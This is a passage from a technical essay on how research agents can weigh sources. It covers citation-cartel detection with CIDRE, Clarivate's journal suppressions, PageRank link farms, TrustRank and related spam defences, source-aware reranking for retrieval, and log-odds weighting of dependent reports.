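CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that *Journal Citation Reports* hadn't suppressed. In 93 of them, a single paper or author made more than 20% of the citations within the group, and in another 19, a single paper or author received more than 20%. Of the rest, 26 had journals that shared at least one editor, and 21 fitted none of these descriptions.

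The table shows five of the groups, with the effect of removing the citations in question.

| Field and year | Source of the excess | Fall in impact factor |
|---|---|---|
| Literature, 2016 | An annual bibliography gave 119 citations to seven journals | At least 57% for each |
| Anthropology, 2018 | Two review articles gave 233 citations | More than 26% for four journals |
| Crystallography, 2017 | Two journals told authors who used a program to cite the paper describing it, which received 594 citations | 22% |
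| Engineering, 2017 | One journal gave 53 citations to another with three of the same editors | 46% |
| Political science, 2019 | 89 of 95 citations went to a special issue whose guest editors sat on the citing journal's board | 26% |

The bibliography had the largest effect but is probably the most innocent case. It was 42 pages long, 40 of them references, and the journal published a similar one every year. The size of an excess is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone arranged it.

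Some cases are harder to explain by field alone. In 2019, one mathematics journal published 150 papers, and 52 of them cited recent papers in a second journal. No single paper or author dominated the citations, but 107 of the 126 authors had never cited the second journal before, and both journals had the same chief editor. This pattern fits an editor asking authors for citations, but doesn't prove that one did.

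Kojaku and colleagues don't call the flagged groups cartels. They recommend using CIDRE to support expert judgement, partly because geography, habit or editorial preference can also concentrate citations.

### Why an agent's 30 pages are too few

A research agent might try the same test on the 435 pairs among 30 retrieved pages. Suppose that, for this subject, the agent should expect an average of 0.3 links per pair, counting links in both directions. Even if nobody has colluded, some pairs will have several links.

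| Links between two pages | Probability by chance | Pairs expected out of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 25.9% | 113 |
| 2 or more | 3.7% | 16 |
| 3 or more | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| 4 or more | 0.027% | 0.1 |
| 5 or more | 0.0016% | 0.007 |

An agent that flagged every pair with at least two links would wrongly flag about 16 pairs. If it corrected for 435 comparisons at the 1% level, a single pair would need five links to be flagged. If it also used CIDRE's minimum of one expected link, the pair would need eight.

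A pair of scientific papers can't reach either number, because a reference list normally names each work once. Two papers can therefore have at most two links, one in each direction, and the corrected test would never flag them, even if their authors were corrupt.

The sample is also a poor guide to how many links to expect. Suppose ten of the 30 pages all link to one another and the other 20 have no links. Each of the ten links to nine pages and is linked from nine, out of 90 links in total. The null model would expect 9 × 9/90, or 0.9, links from one page in the cluster to another, and the agent would observe 1. The cluster seems normal because it supplies all the links in the sample, which raises the expected number almost to the observed one.

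Link data from outside the sample would show whether the pages link to each other more than expected. Suppose each of the ten pages gives and receives 30 links in a subject with 90,000 links. The expected number of links from one page to another is 30 × 30/90,000, or 0.01. There are 90 possible links among the ten pages, so the agent should expect about 0.9 links among them.

For papers, the agent should use a citation graph that covers the whole field, including papers it didn't retrieve. It should also test the journals or authors behind its papers instead of the individual papers. Thirty retrieved papers might include only one or two citations from journal A to journal B, while the full graph contains 80 in a year.

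The graph needs to record how many citations each journal and author gives and receives each year, so that the agent can work out how many citations to expect. The graph should also keep retracted papers and mark them as retracted. Editors' names would help the agent interpret a flag, but Kojaku and colleagues had to collect them from journals' websites.

An agent should also consider citations to older papers, which CIDRE leaves out. Two groups that have cited each other's work for 15 years may barely change this year's impact factors but still make their claims seem much better established.

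Choosing a comparison group is difficult because a search returns pages on one narrow question. Researchers who study that question will cite each other more than the average for their discipline, so a comparison with all of medicine, for example, could make an honest specialty look like a cartel. The agent should instead compare the group with other researchers on the same question. If the graph has none, the agent can't tell a cartel from a small field by counting citations.

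CIDRE's code is public, so a developer could run it on a large citation graph in advance. The agent could then look up each journal it finds without making the user wait for the analysis.

### How Clarivate suppresses journals

Clarivate runs its own checks every year, and its *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) describes two kinds of distortion. In self-citation, a journal cites itself unusually often. In citation stacking, a donor journal cites a recipient journal unusually often, and the citations are concentrated in the two years that count towards the impact factor.

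For self-citation, Clarivate ranks the journals in each subject with and without their self-citations and checks how far each one moves. For stacking, it considers what share of the recipient's citations come from the donor and how many of those citations fall in the two-year window. It also looks for individual papers that cite the recipient almost exclusively. It doesn't suppress new journals for stacking, because citations to them naturally go to recent papers.

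A suppressed journal loses its impact factor for one year but stays in Clarivate's Web of Science index. Publishers can appeal if they have supporting data. Clarivate reports its findings without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

In 2025, Clarivate suppressed 20 journals, 16 for self-citation and four for stacking. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives the figures behind each decision. The journal *Media Education* supplied 92% of the citations in its own impact factor. The two cases of stacking were less extreme:

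| Recipient | Donor | Share of the recipient's impact-factor citations that came from the donor | Share of the donor's citations to the recipient that fell in the two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chemical Methodologies* | *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* | 17% | 87% |
| *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology* | *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* | 31% | 83% |

The publisher of *Chemical Methodologies* told Retraction Watch (2025) that the decision was wrong, and attributed the citations to overlapping subjects and recent advances in the field. Wiley, which publishes the donor journal, found no integrity issues in an internal investigation and appealed. A null model can test whether the overlap explains the citations, because it predicts how many a shared subject should produce. Clarivate compares journals with others in their subject category, but its published figures don't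 include an expected number of citations for each pair of journals.

Clarivate suppressed only eight of 22,643 journals in 2026, according to *Sesión D5*, a Clarivate training presentation (Delgado, 2026). The fall from 20 doesn't show that manipulation has become rarer, because the annual total partly reflects which journals Clarivate covers and has ranged from three in 2022 to 33 in 2020. The total rose from four in 2023 to 17 in 2024, just after the ranking added about 7,200 journals (Retraction Watch, 2024). The mix of reasons for suppression also changes. In 2024, 11 of the 17 journals lost their impact factors for stacking, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

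If *Journal Citation Reports* has suppressed a journal, an agent can treat that as a reason to check the journal's citation counts, but it shouldn't assume that an unsuppressed journal has a clean record. *Journal Citation Reports* suppressed no pairs of journals for citations made in 2019, a year in which CIDRE flagged seven groups.

### Required and bought citations

One of those seven groups went a long time without consequences after it was flagged. It consisted of three surgery journals, two of which told authors to cite a guideline on writing case reports. The third, the *International Journal of Surgery*, had published the guideline, and the guideline's author was an editor there and at one of the other two. In 2019, the other two journals cited the guideline 483 times. Without those citations, the third journal's impact factor would have been 20% lower.

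The journals had made a similar demand for an earlier version of the guideline, which received more than 550 citations in both 2017 and 2018. The new version began to count towards the impact factor just as the old one stopped. Regular updates to a guideline could produce the same timing, so the timing alone doesn't show intent.

Kojaku and colleagues published these findings in 2021. In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported in *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon's publishing empire* that required citations had helped raise the journal's impact factor. A week later, Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from a group of surgery journals that included it, and in April the publisher, Wolters Kluwer, dropped some of the citation requirements (Retraction Watch, 2026).

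Required citations are fairly easy to detect because they come from a few journals and go to one paper. Citations an author buys may be much harder to find. If a seller places 80 of them in one journal that gives 400 citations a year, the excess will stand out, as it did for journal A. But the seller could place two in each of 40 journals. Even if each journal is expected to give only one citation to the buyer's journal, it will give two or more by chance 26% of the time, so CIDRE would flag none of the 40.

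A test for bought citations should therefore focus on the author who benefits. An agent could add up an author's citations across all journals and check whether many came from papers on unrelated subjects, or from reference lists that each name several of the author's works. This requires a graph of papers and authors, which is much larger than a graph of journals and produces more groups for people to inspect.

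### What a flag should change

Members of a cartel cite each other whether or not their findings are true, so their citations add no evidence, just as the agreement of Goldman's blind follower adds none. The data in their papers have to be judged separately, because an experiment doesn't become less accurate when its author later trades citations.

Suppose a paper with reliability 0.8 raises a claim's probability from 10% to 31%, as in the earlier examples. The agent also treats each of ten citations to the paper as weak, independent support that multiplies the odds by 1.2, which raises the probability to 73%. If the agent then learns that eight of the ten citations came from a cartel, it should drop those eight, which leaves 39%. If all ten came from the cartel, it should return to 31%, the probability from the paper alone. Ignoring the paper as well would return the probability to 10% and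 discard an experiment that nobody has faulted.

For example, two journals required the crystallography paper's 594 citations, so those citations don't show that 594 groups independently judged the program to be the best available. But they also give no reason to think that the program makes mistakes.

When an agent corrects a journal's citation count, it should remove only the excess. Journal A cited journal B 80 times, and their field explained only 10 of those citations, so B's count should fall by 70, from 500 to 430. Removing all 80 would penalise B for the 10 citations that any journal in its position would receive.

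A journal's impact factor is weak evidence about a single paper, even when nobody has manipulated it. Clarivate warns in *Journal Citation Reports 2026* that journal-level indicators aren't designed to assess individual papers or researchers. A high citation count doesn't show that a paper is sound either. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes an analysis of 172 clinical trial papers by one author, in which retractions and other editorial warnings had little effect on how often researchers cited the papers.

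The findings of papers in flagged groups could also be less reliable on average, because people who manipulate citations may cut corners elsewhere. Retraction Watch reports in *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* that when the journal *Heliyon* audited its papers, it found citation manipulation along with compromised peer review and irregular authorship, and retracted more than 650 articles.

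However, Kojaku and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of papers in the groups they flagged, so an agent has no sound basis for deciding how much less to trust a flagged paper. Many of the flags also came from bibliographies, reviews and software papers, where there is little reason to suspect the research. An agent should check a flagged paper more closely, starting with whether the journal has retracted it or published a warning about it, whether its data are available, and whether anyone outside the group has repeated the work. If the agent finds a problem, it can trust the paper less for that reason.

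## Spreading trust from vetted sources

An agent can't check every source as closely as a flagged paper deserves. Search engines had the same problem with billions of web pages, many built only to raise other pages' rank. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed that an expert vet a small seed set of sites and that a program then spread trust from those sites along their links. An agent can spread trust along citations in a similar way, but a cluster of sources can still exploit this method if even one trusted source cites it.

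### What a link farm gains from PageRank

PageRank, the link-based ranking method that Google made famous, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. The score is the share of time a reader would spend on the page if they clicked a random link on each page with probability c, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumped to a random page on the web. Each page splits 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives (1 − c)/N from the jumps, where N is the number of pages on the web. A page that nobody links to therefore scores 0.15/N. The average score is 1/N if every page links to at least one other page.

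Link farms exploit the jumps, because every new page brings a little score with it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design for a spammer who has one target page and k other pages. The k pages should link only to the target, and the target should link back to them. If p is the target's score and q is the score of each other page, then:

q = cp/k + (1 − c)/N

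p = ckq + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p(1 − c²) = (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N. Since 1 − c² is (1 − c)(1 + c), the target's score is:

p = (1 + ck)/((1 + c)N)

For c = 0.85 and k = 100, the target's score is (86/1.85)/N, or about 46/N. A hundred worthless pages therefore give the target about 46 times the average score, and about 310 times the score of a page that nobody links to.

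Much of the gain comes from the target's links back to the other pages. The target passes 85% of its score to them, and they return 85% of that, so about 72% of the score comes back each round. This multiplies the target's score by 1 + 0.7225 + 0.7225² + …, which equals 1/(1 − c²) with c = 0.85, or about 3.6. Without the links back, the target's score would be only 12.9/N.

Two spammers can gain even more by working together. If each has a farm of 100 pages, and the two targets link only to each other, both targets rise from 46/N to 86/N. However, *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey by Castillo and Davison (2011), describes a result showing that a group's own links can multiply its total PageRank by at most 1/(1 − c), or 6.7. To gain more, the group needs more pages or more links from outside.

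### TrustRank on six pages

In TrustRank, the imaginary reader always jumps to a vetted seed page instead of to any page on the web. A link farm can then no longer gain score by adding pages, because the jumps never reach them.

The method has four steps:

1. A program ranks possible seeds by how much of the web they can reach. It does this by running PageRank with every link reversed, so a page scores well if it links to many pages that themselves link to many others.
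2. A person inspects the top candidates and keeps the good ones.
3. The program divides a total trust of 1 equally among the seeds and gives every other page zero.
4. In each round, every page passes 85% of its trust to the pages it links to, in equal parts, and the seeds receive a further 0.15 between them. Gyöngyi and colleagues used 20 rounds.

The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. It reduces trust with each step from a seed because pages further away are less certain to be good. It also divides a page's trust among its links, because someone who lists three links has probably chosen them more carefully than someone who lists 300.

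Suppose a small web has six pages, and page A is the only seed. A links to B and C, which both link back to A. D is a legitimate page that links to B, but no page links to D. E and F are a link farm and link only to each other. In the first round, A passes 0.425 to each of B and C and receives 0.15 as the seed. In the second, B and C together return 0.7225, which brings A to 0.8725. The scores fluctuate before settling at the values in the third column of the table.

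| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | PageRank if C also links to E | TrustRank if C also links to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 0.308 | 0.541 | 0.164 | 0.327 |
| B | 0.177 | 0.230 | 0.116 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.156 | 0.230 | 0.095 | 0.139 |
| D (no incoming links) | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| E (farm) | 0.167 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.213 |
| F (farm) | 0.167 | 0 | 0.290 | 0.181 |

PageRank ranks both farm pages above C. TrustRank gives the farm pages a score of zero, but it also gives D zero, so its scores don't distinguish an honest page that nobody has noticed from a farm page.

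Suppose C has an open message board, and a spammer posts a link to E there. E receives 0.059 from C, and the loop between E and F multiplies this by 3.6, to 0.213, which is more than B or C has. The example exaggerates the damage, because a real page usually has many more links and passes little trust along each. But the factor of 3.6 is the same on a web of any size, and whether the farm has one supporting page or a thousand. TrustRank therefore still rewards linking in a circle, although it removes the reward for adding pages.

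Castillo and Davison describe two remedies. The first treats all the pages on a domain as a single page, which removes the links between them, so spammers have to pay for more domains. The second, by Hopcroft and Sheldon, scores a page by how soon the imaginary reader first arrives there. If the reader starts only from seeds, E's score no longer depends on its loop with F, because nothing after the first visit to E counts.

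### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the several billion pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, which they grouped into about 31 million sites. Many of the top candidates for seeds turned out to be spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and dropped those that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected the first 1,250 and kept 178. Each belonged to an identifiable organisation, such as a government body, a university or a company, so it was unlikely to deteriorate soon.

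To test the results, the researchers ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The first group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group, 1,000 in all, and could classify 748 of them. Of these, 613 were good and 135 were spam. They then used TrustRank to make groups of the same sizes.

The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, while spam made up almost 20% of the second PageRank group and half of the ninth and tenth. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell an average of seven groups under TrustRank.

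TrustRank was less useful further down the ranking. Its top ten groups included 55% of the good sites in the sample, but 14% of the sampled sites in those groups were spam, compared with 18% in the whole sample. About 43% of all sites scored zero because no other sites linked to them. So although a very high score was good evidence that a site wasn't spam, a low score was only weak evidence of spam.

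One of the researchers did all the vetting, after learning from experts at search engines, so the results could reflect one person's judgement. The researcher also checked whether sites tried to deceive search engines, not whether their content was true. Castillo and Davison treat spam and quality as separate properties, and note that Google temporarily removed the carmaker BMW's German site from its index in 2006. An agent looking for accurate sources needs seeds that people have vetted for accuracy.

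### Finding pages that live off their own farm

A page with a high PageRank and little trust is suspicious. Spam mass, another measure in Castillo and Davison's survey, is the part of a page's PageRank that comes from spam pages. A program estimates it by calculating the PageRank the page would get from known good pages alone and subtracting this from its full PageRank. The estimate requires a seed set about ten times larger than TrustRank's, with many kinds of good page, because any good page missing from the set counts as spam.

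Suppose an agent knows that A, B, C and D are good. After C links to E, E has a PageRank of 0.311, the highest of the six pages. The four good pages contribute 0.145 of this, and E's own farm contributes the other 0.167, or 54%. TrustRank alone would place E second, but E's spam mass shows how much it relies on its farm.

An honest community that nobody has vetted would also have a high spam mass. If an agent's seeds were all in English, for example, a group of Korean laboratories that mostly cite one another could look like a farm. An agent that finds a high spam mass should therefore look for someone who can vet the community rather than discard its papers.

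### Spreading distrust backwards

Distrust should flow in the opposite direction to trust. Anyone can link to an honest page, so a link from a spammer is not evidence against it, but a page's owner chooses which pages to link to. The BadRank method therefore starts from known spam and passes distrust to the pages that link to it, then to the pages that link to those. Krishnan and Raj took a similar approach in *Web Spam Detection with Anti-Trust Rank* (2006).

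Wu and Davison (2005), in *Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages*, object that distrust can spread too far. If a student's homepage joins a link exchange, the page may deserve a penalty, but the university department that links to it doesn't. In the six-page example, if F is known spam and C links to E, BadRank gives a distrust score of 0.152 to C, which made the bad link, and 0.157 to A, the vetted seed. A scores worse because it links to both B and C and receives all the distrust that C passes on.

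One solution is to limit how far distrust spreads. Castillo and Davison report that Guha and colleagues got good results by spreading trust over many steps but distrust over only one. Wu and Davison instead penalise a page only if it has at least three links to pages they have already marked as bad.

### Deleting a farm's links without deleting its pages

Wu and Davison first mark a page as bad if at least three other domains both link to it and receive links from it. They then mark any page with at least three links to marked pages, and repeat this until they find no more. Finally, they delete the links between marked pages but keep the pages, which can still rank highly through outside links.

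Wu and Davison tested their method on data from the Swiss search engine search.ch, which had a list of 732 known spam sites. The method found 730 of them, but it marked 70,401 of the 317,640 domains (22%), and many of these were honest. It marked the Swiss federal government's site because that site exchanges links with the national library, the civilian service and the energy office. Deleting every marked page would have removed the government's site from the index. When the site lost only those links, it stayed in the top group because many other sites link to it.

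In a separate test, 28 people rated search results for 20 queries. They judged 72.6% of the top ten results relevant after Wu and Davison's method removed the farm links, compared with 23.6% for HITS, another link-based ranking method, and 42.8% for an improved version of HITS. The comparison overstates the benefit of removing links, because the researchers also switched to a simpler ranking method, a weighted count of incoming links.

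An agent could use Wu and Davison's rule as a quick first check, but before it discounts any links, it should compare their number with the number a null model predicts, as CIDRE does.

### How the choice of seeds favours large communities

*Topical TrustRank* (Wu, Goel and Davison, 2006) showed that TrustRank favours topics with many seeds, because a page's score is the average of the scores it would get from each topic's seeds alone, weighted by the number of seeds on each topic.

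Suppose 90 seeds are about sport and 10 are about image processing. If a spammer tricks a few sports sites into linking to a spam page, the page might receive 1% of the trust from the sports seeds, which adds 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, to its overall score. A good page on image processing that receives 5% of the trust from the image-processing seeds gains only 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The spam page ranks higher because sport has more seeds.

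To fix this, Wu and colleagues add the topic scores without weighting them by the number of seeds, which gives the good page 0.05 and the spam page 0.01. They tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites, using 20,005 seeds from a web directory that covered 20 topics. They counted how many of 3,589 known spam sites ended up in the top ten of 20 groups.

| Method | Known spam sites in the top ten groups |
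|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Seeds split at random (average of ten trials) | 55 |
| Seeds split by topic | 42 |
| Seeds split by topic, with further refinements | 33 |

The random splits gave from 46 to 74 spam sites, so most of the improvement came from using real topics. The refinements included using narrower topics and dropping the least trusted half of the seeds in each topic. Some filtering was necessary because 95 of the known spam sites were in the directory that supplied the seeds.

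However, equal weighting lets a spam page that gets a link from a small community gain more trust than before, because that community has fewer good pages to share its trust. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They also found that even with 194,000 listed pages as seeds, about 80% of the 65 million pages in another dataset received no trust.

A search engine that produces one ranking for all purposes has to combine its topic scores, but an agent has a specific question to answer, so it can limit itself to scores from seeds on that subject. For a question about a drug, the seeds might be medicines regulators and trial registers; for one about wages, they might be national statistical offices. A popular sports site then can't pass trust to a page about drug safety unless the drug seeds lead to the sports site.

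### Citations in place of links

TrustRank works on any network of references, but a paper, unlike a web page, normally cites only older work, so trust passes from newer papers to older ones. If an agent's newest seed is a review from 2023, no paper from 2025 can receive trust from it, however good the paper is. The agent should treat a recent paper's score of zero as missing information and judge the paper by its data and methods or by its authors' record.

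Publication order also prevents most citation loops. An older paper can't normally cite a newer one, so trust that enters a group of papers can't circulate and multiply by 3.6. This protection disappears if the agent scores journals or authors, because two journals can cite each other every year. Scoring individual papers is therefore safer against a citation cartel, but scoring journals gives new papers some trust from the start. An agent could use both and investigate papers whose trust comes mainly from their journal.

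Choosing seeds by how many papers they reach through citations would favour review articles with long reference lists. In the myositis literature that Greenberg studied, a program would probably have proposed the four reviews that most citation paths ran through, and an expert who checked only that they were genuine would have accepted them. Trust would then have flowed to the laboratory whose claim they supported. Before accepting a review as a seed, an expert should check that it also cites the studies that contradict the claim it supports.

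TrustRank also counts a citation as an endorsement when a trusted paper cites another to refute it. Castillo and Davison describe two partial remedies for this problem on the web. A proposal called VoteLinks would have let authors mark each link as a vote for, a vote against or an abstention. The more widely used "nofollow" label marks links that search engines should not treat as a sign of trust. Castillo and Davison also report that Massa and Hayes studied Epinions, a site where members rated one another, and found that PageRank scores based on all the ratings differed substantially from scores based only on the positive ones.

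Papers carry no such labels, so an agent has to read the sentence around each citation and classify the citation as supportive, neutral or critical. It should spread trust only along supportive citations. In the six-page example, if C cites E only to refute it, removing that citation lowers E's score from 0.213 to zero. A neutral citation, such as one identifying the software used, should pass no trust to the cited paper's other claims.

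The agent should record a critical citation as evidence against the particular claim, not as a reason to distrust everything the cited paper's authors have written. If it spread distrust from a retracted paper to every paper that cites it, it would also penalise the papers that exposed the errors. It should pass distrust only to papers that cite the retracted work supportively, and preferably only to those published after the retraction.

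Reading citations this way wouldn't have solved the myositis problem, because so few citations in that network were critical that removing them would barely have changed where trust went. TrustRank also can't make up for missing citations, since it passes trust only along existing ones.

### Multiplying search results by source reliability

A simpler approach is to skip the network and score each document by its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on a system that retrieves documents for a language model. The system first measures how similar each document is to the query, then multiplies the similarity by a reliability score:

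| Type of source | Score |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

For example, a blog post with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.40, and a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.475, so the paper ranks higher.

The researchers used 120 health documents, ten of which contained false medical claims written to match the test queries. For each of ten queries, the system took the 15 most similar documents, rescored them and returned the top five. The share of returned documents that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%.

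False documents were much harder to remove. They filled 16 of the 50 places before the change and 14 after it. Their number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The two increases may have occurred because the new scores pushed out harmless documents that also came from low-scoring sources. The rise in relevant documents therefore doesn't show that the new scores remove false ones, particularly since the researchers defined relevance by topic, not accuracy.

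The test was also easy for the method, because every false document was honestly labeled as user-generated or AI-generated. Someone who published a false claim under a label such as "peer-reviewed" could avoid the penalty. The researchers chose the scores by hand and didn't test whether the improvements were statistically significant. They recommend adding a check of each document's content.

An agent shouldn't use these scores as reliabilities when it calculates odds. A reliability of 0.40 would mean that a user's post makes a claim less likely to be true, since 0.4/0.6 is below 1. These scores, like TrustRank scores, only rank sources. To turn either kind into a reliability, a developer would have to check a sample of claims from sources at each score level and count how many were correct.

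### Why trusted sources can still be copies

Trust helps an agent estimate how likely a source is to be right, while independence determines how much a second source adds to the first. Castillo and Davison point out that a claim can deserve belief because several independent sources make it, even if nobody has assessed those sources. A reputable source can also be wrong when many independent but less trusted sources contradict it.

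Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 10%, and ten respected newspapers print the same agency story confirming it. If the story has a reliability of 0.9, it multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability to 50%. The other nine newspapers add nothing if they printed the story without checking it. Now suppose three bloggers, each with a reliability of only 0.7, investigate a similar claim independently and all confirm it. They multiply the odds by 12.7, which raises the probability to 59%.

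An agent that ranked sources by trust alone would prefer the ten newspapers. Raising the standard for sources can even increase the share of copies among them, because the most trusted outlets often print stories from the same news agencies.

An agent also shouldn't assume that two sources are related just because they get their trust from the same seed. A medicines regulator might link to two university hospitals that ran separate trials. Both hospitals would receive trust from the regulator, but their results would still be two pieces of evidence.

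## Combining the methods in an agent's source weights

Once an agent has estimated how reliable its sources are and which of them share an origin, it can combine both estimates in one calculation. Suppose it is checking whether a supplement shortens colds and finds twelve pages. Eight repeat the manufacturer's press release, one describes a separate study that agrees, and three describe separate studies that found no effect. If the claim starts at even odds and every report has a reliability of 0.65, each report adds or subtracts 0.62 on the log-odds scale.

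If the agent counts pages, nine support the claim and three oppose it, so the probability that the claim is true is 98%. If it counts the press release once, two reports support the claim and three oppose it, and the probability falls to 35%.

### The procedure

The agent works through one claim at a time:

1. Group the reports by origin, on both sides of the question.
2. Set a range for the dependence within each group.
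3. Set a reliability for each group, based on how often similar sources have been right about this subject.
4. Remove any part of that reliability that rests on citations or links from a cartel, a link farm or the group's own pages.
5. Convert each group into an effective number of reports and add up the log-odds.
6. Repeat the sum with other plausible values for each unknown. If the verdict changes, investigate that unknown and return to step 1.
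7. Tell the reader the verdict, the number of origins on each side and anything still unresolved.

The sum in step 5 is:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + the sum over all groups of ± n × ln[r/(1 − r)]

In this formula, n is a group's effective number of reports and r is the reliability of those reports. The sign is plus if the group supports the claim and minus if it opposes it. In the example, the press release and the four studies are five separate origins. If each counts as one report, the sum is 0 + 0.62 + 0.62 − 3 × 0.62 = −0.62, which gives a probability of 35%.

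### How much the eight pages depend on each other

The agent needs a range in step 2 because, as Bara proved, reports alone can't always reveal how dependent they are. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, cautions that the effective-number formula doesn't apply directly when the correlation is unknown, and that two items can be dependent even if a provenance record shows no link between them.

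The table shows how the example changes with the dependence among the eight pages. The exact columns use Shao and colleagues' model, extended from three reports to eight. In that model, each page passes on the judgment of a shared source, sometimes with a mistake of its own.

| Dependence | Weight of the eight pages, formula | Weight of the eight pages, exact | Probability of the claim, formula | Probability of the claim, exact |
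|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 4.71 | 2.83 | 84% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 2.12 | 70% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 2.58 | 1.77 | 59% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 47% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 38% | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 35% | 35% |

The conclusion changes when the eight pages are worth two reports, because each side then has three. This happens at a dependence of 0.43 under the formula but 0.23 in the exact model, because the formula gives too much weight to large, loosely dependent groups. At a dependence of 0.3, an agent that used the formula would favour a claim that the evidence is slightly against. The formula is still a quick way to check whether the dependence matters.

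The agent should then open the press release and find out whether any of the eight pages includes independent checking. Once the agent has read the release, pages that only repeat it add no evidence. If none of the eight includes independent checking, the probability is 35%.

Suppose one reporter asked for the trial data before publishing, and would have caught a false release 46% of the time. The reporter's agreement then multiplies the odds by 1/0.54, about as much as another independent report would, and the claim returns to even odds. Light checks for all eight pages would have the same effect if each check had a 7.5% chance of catching a false release and no two used the same method or contact.

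The agent can look for checks by removing the release's own sentences from each page and reading what is left. An outside expert, a request for data or a figure that isn't in the release suggests that the reporter did some checking. But a search shows only the outlets that published, and eight stories are weaker evidence if forty other outlets looked into the release and ran nothing.

### Reliability without counting popularity twice

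Since trust scores like those of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon only rank sources, the agent has to estimate the reliability in step 3 by checking a source's past claims on the same subject. A manufacturer may be accurate about a supplement's ingredients but not about its benefits.

In the example, the probability of the claim depends heavily on the release's reliability. If manufacturers' releases about health benefits are right only 55% of the time, the probability falls from 35% to 26%. If they are right about 78% of the time, the release carries as much weight as two of the studies, and the probability returns to 50%.

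The agent can also count popularity twice. Suppose the eight pages link to the manufacturer's site, and a link-based trust score raises the site's reliability from 0.65 to 0.8. Even if the agent counts the release only once, those links raise the probability to 54%. The agent should therefore leave them out of the trust score whether or not a link-farm test flags them. The test is useful for links from outside the group, such as those from 200 unrelated sites that all belong to one farm.

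If two of the three opposing studies appeared in journals that trade citations, their reliability stays at 0.65, as long as that figure came from checking past studies on the subject and not from citation counts.

### When to search again

The dependence among the eight pages is one of several unknowns that could change the verdict. The table varies three of them one at a time, starting from a baseline that gives the release and each study the weight of one report.

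| Unknown | Range | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence among the eight pages | 1 down to 0.1 | 35% to 63% |
| Dependence among the three opposing studies | 0 up to 1 | 35% to 65% |
| Reliability of the press release | 0.55 up to 0.8 | 26% to 54% |

The second row is easy to overlook, because an agent that has just found copying among eight pages may not think to check the three opposing studies. If those studies all analysed the same patients, they might provide little more evidence than one report. In the exact model, a dependence of only 0.19 among them is enough to return the claim to even odds.

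Since any of these unknowns could reverse the verdict, the agent should start with the easiest to resolve. It can quickly compare the patients in the three papers, but nobody may have compiled the track record of the manufacturer's press releases. The agent should also vary the unknowns together, because two that can't change the verdict separately may change it in combination.

Some agents search for a fixed number of rounds instead. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a rule that depends on the evidence found so far. The paper's agent, ProClaim, passes its evidence to a small trained model that estimates whether the evidence is sufficient, and stops when the model's score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. This rule gave better verdicts in fewer steps than a fixed number of rounds.

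Their results also show the danger of stopping a search too soon. On 406 claims from molecular biology, a language model that read five retrieved abstracts matched the expert label only 52.2% of the time. It rejected too many claims, partly because it treated a lack of support in those abstracts as evidence against the claim.

ProClaim's stopping rule doesn't depend on whether papers share an origin, and neither do some of the labels used to test it. In one of the five sets of claims, a claim counts as supported if at least five papers agree on it. An agent that handles source clusters needs a stricter rule, such as stopping only when every plausible value of the unknowns gives the same verdict. If it runs out of time first, it should answer that the question is undecided. Metales and colleagues likewise recommend that models be able to say there isn't yet enough independent evidence.

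### Removing copies before the model reads them

An agent can deal with copies by removing them before the language model sees the evidence, or by leaving them in and telling the model how they are related. Metales and colleagues tested removal by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. They used their text-similarity and entity-novelty detectors to find copy chains, then showed a model only the earliest report from each chain. The model decided whether to accept each claim, and the table shows the percentage accepted.

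| Type of claim | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with ten reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, with ten rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, with ten rewrites that add invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two outlets that coordinate without copying | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

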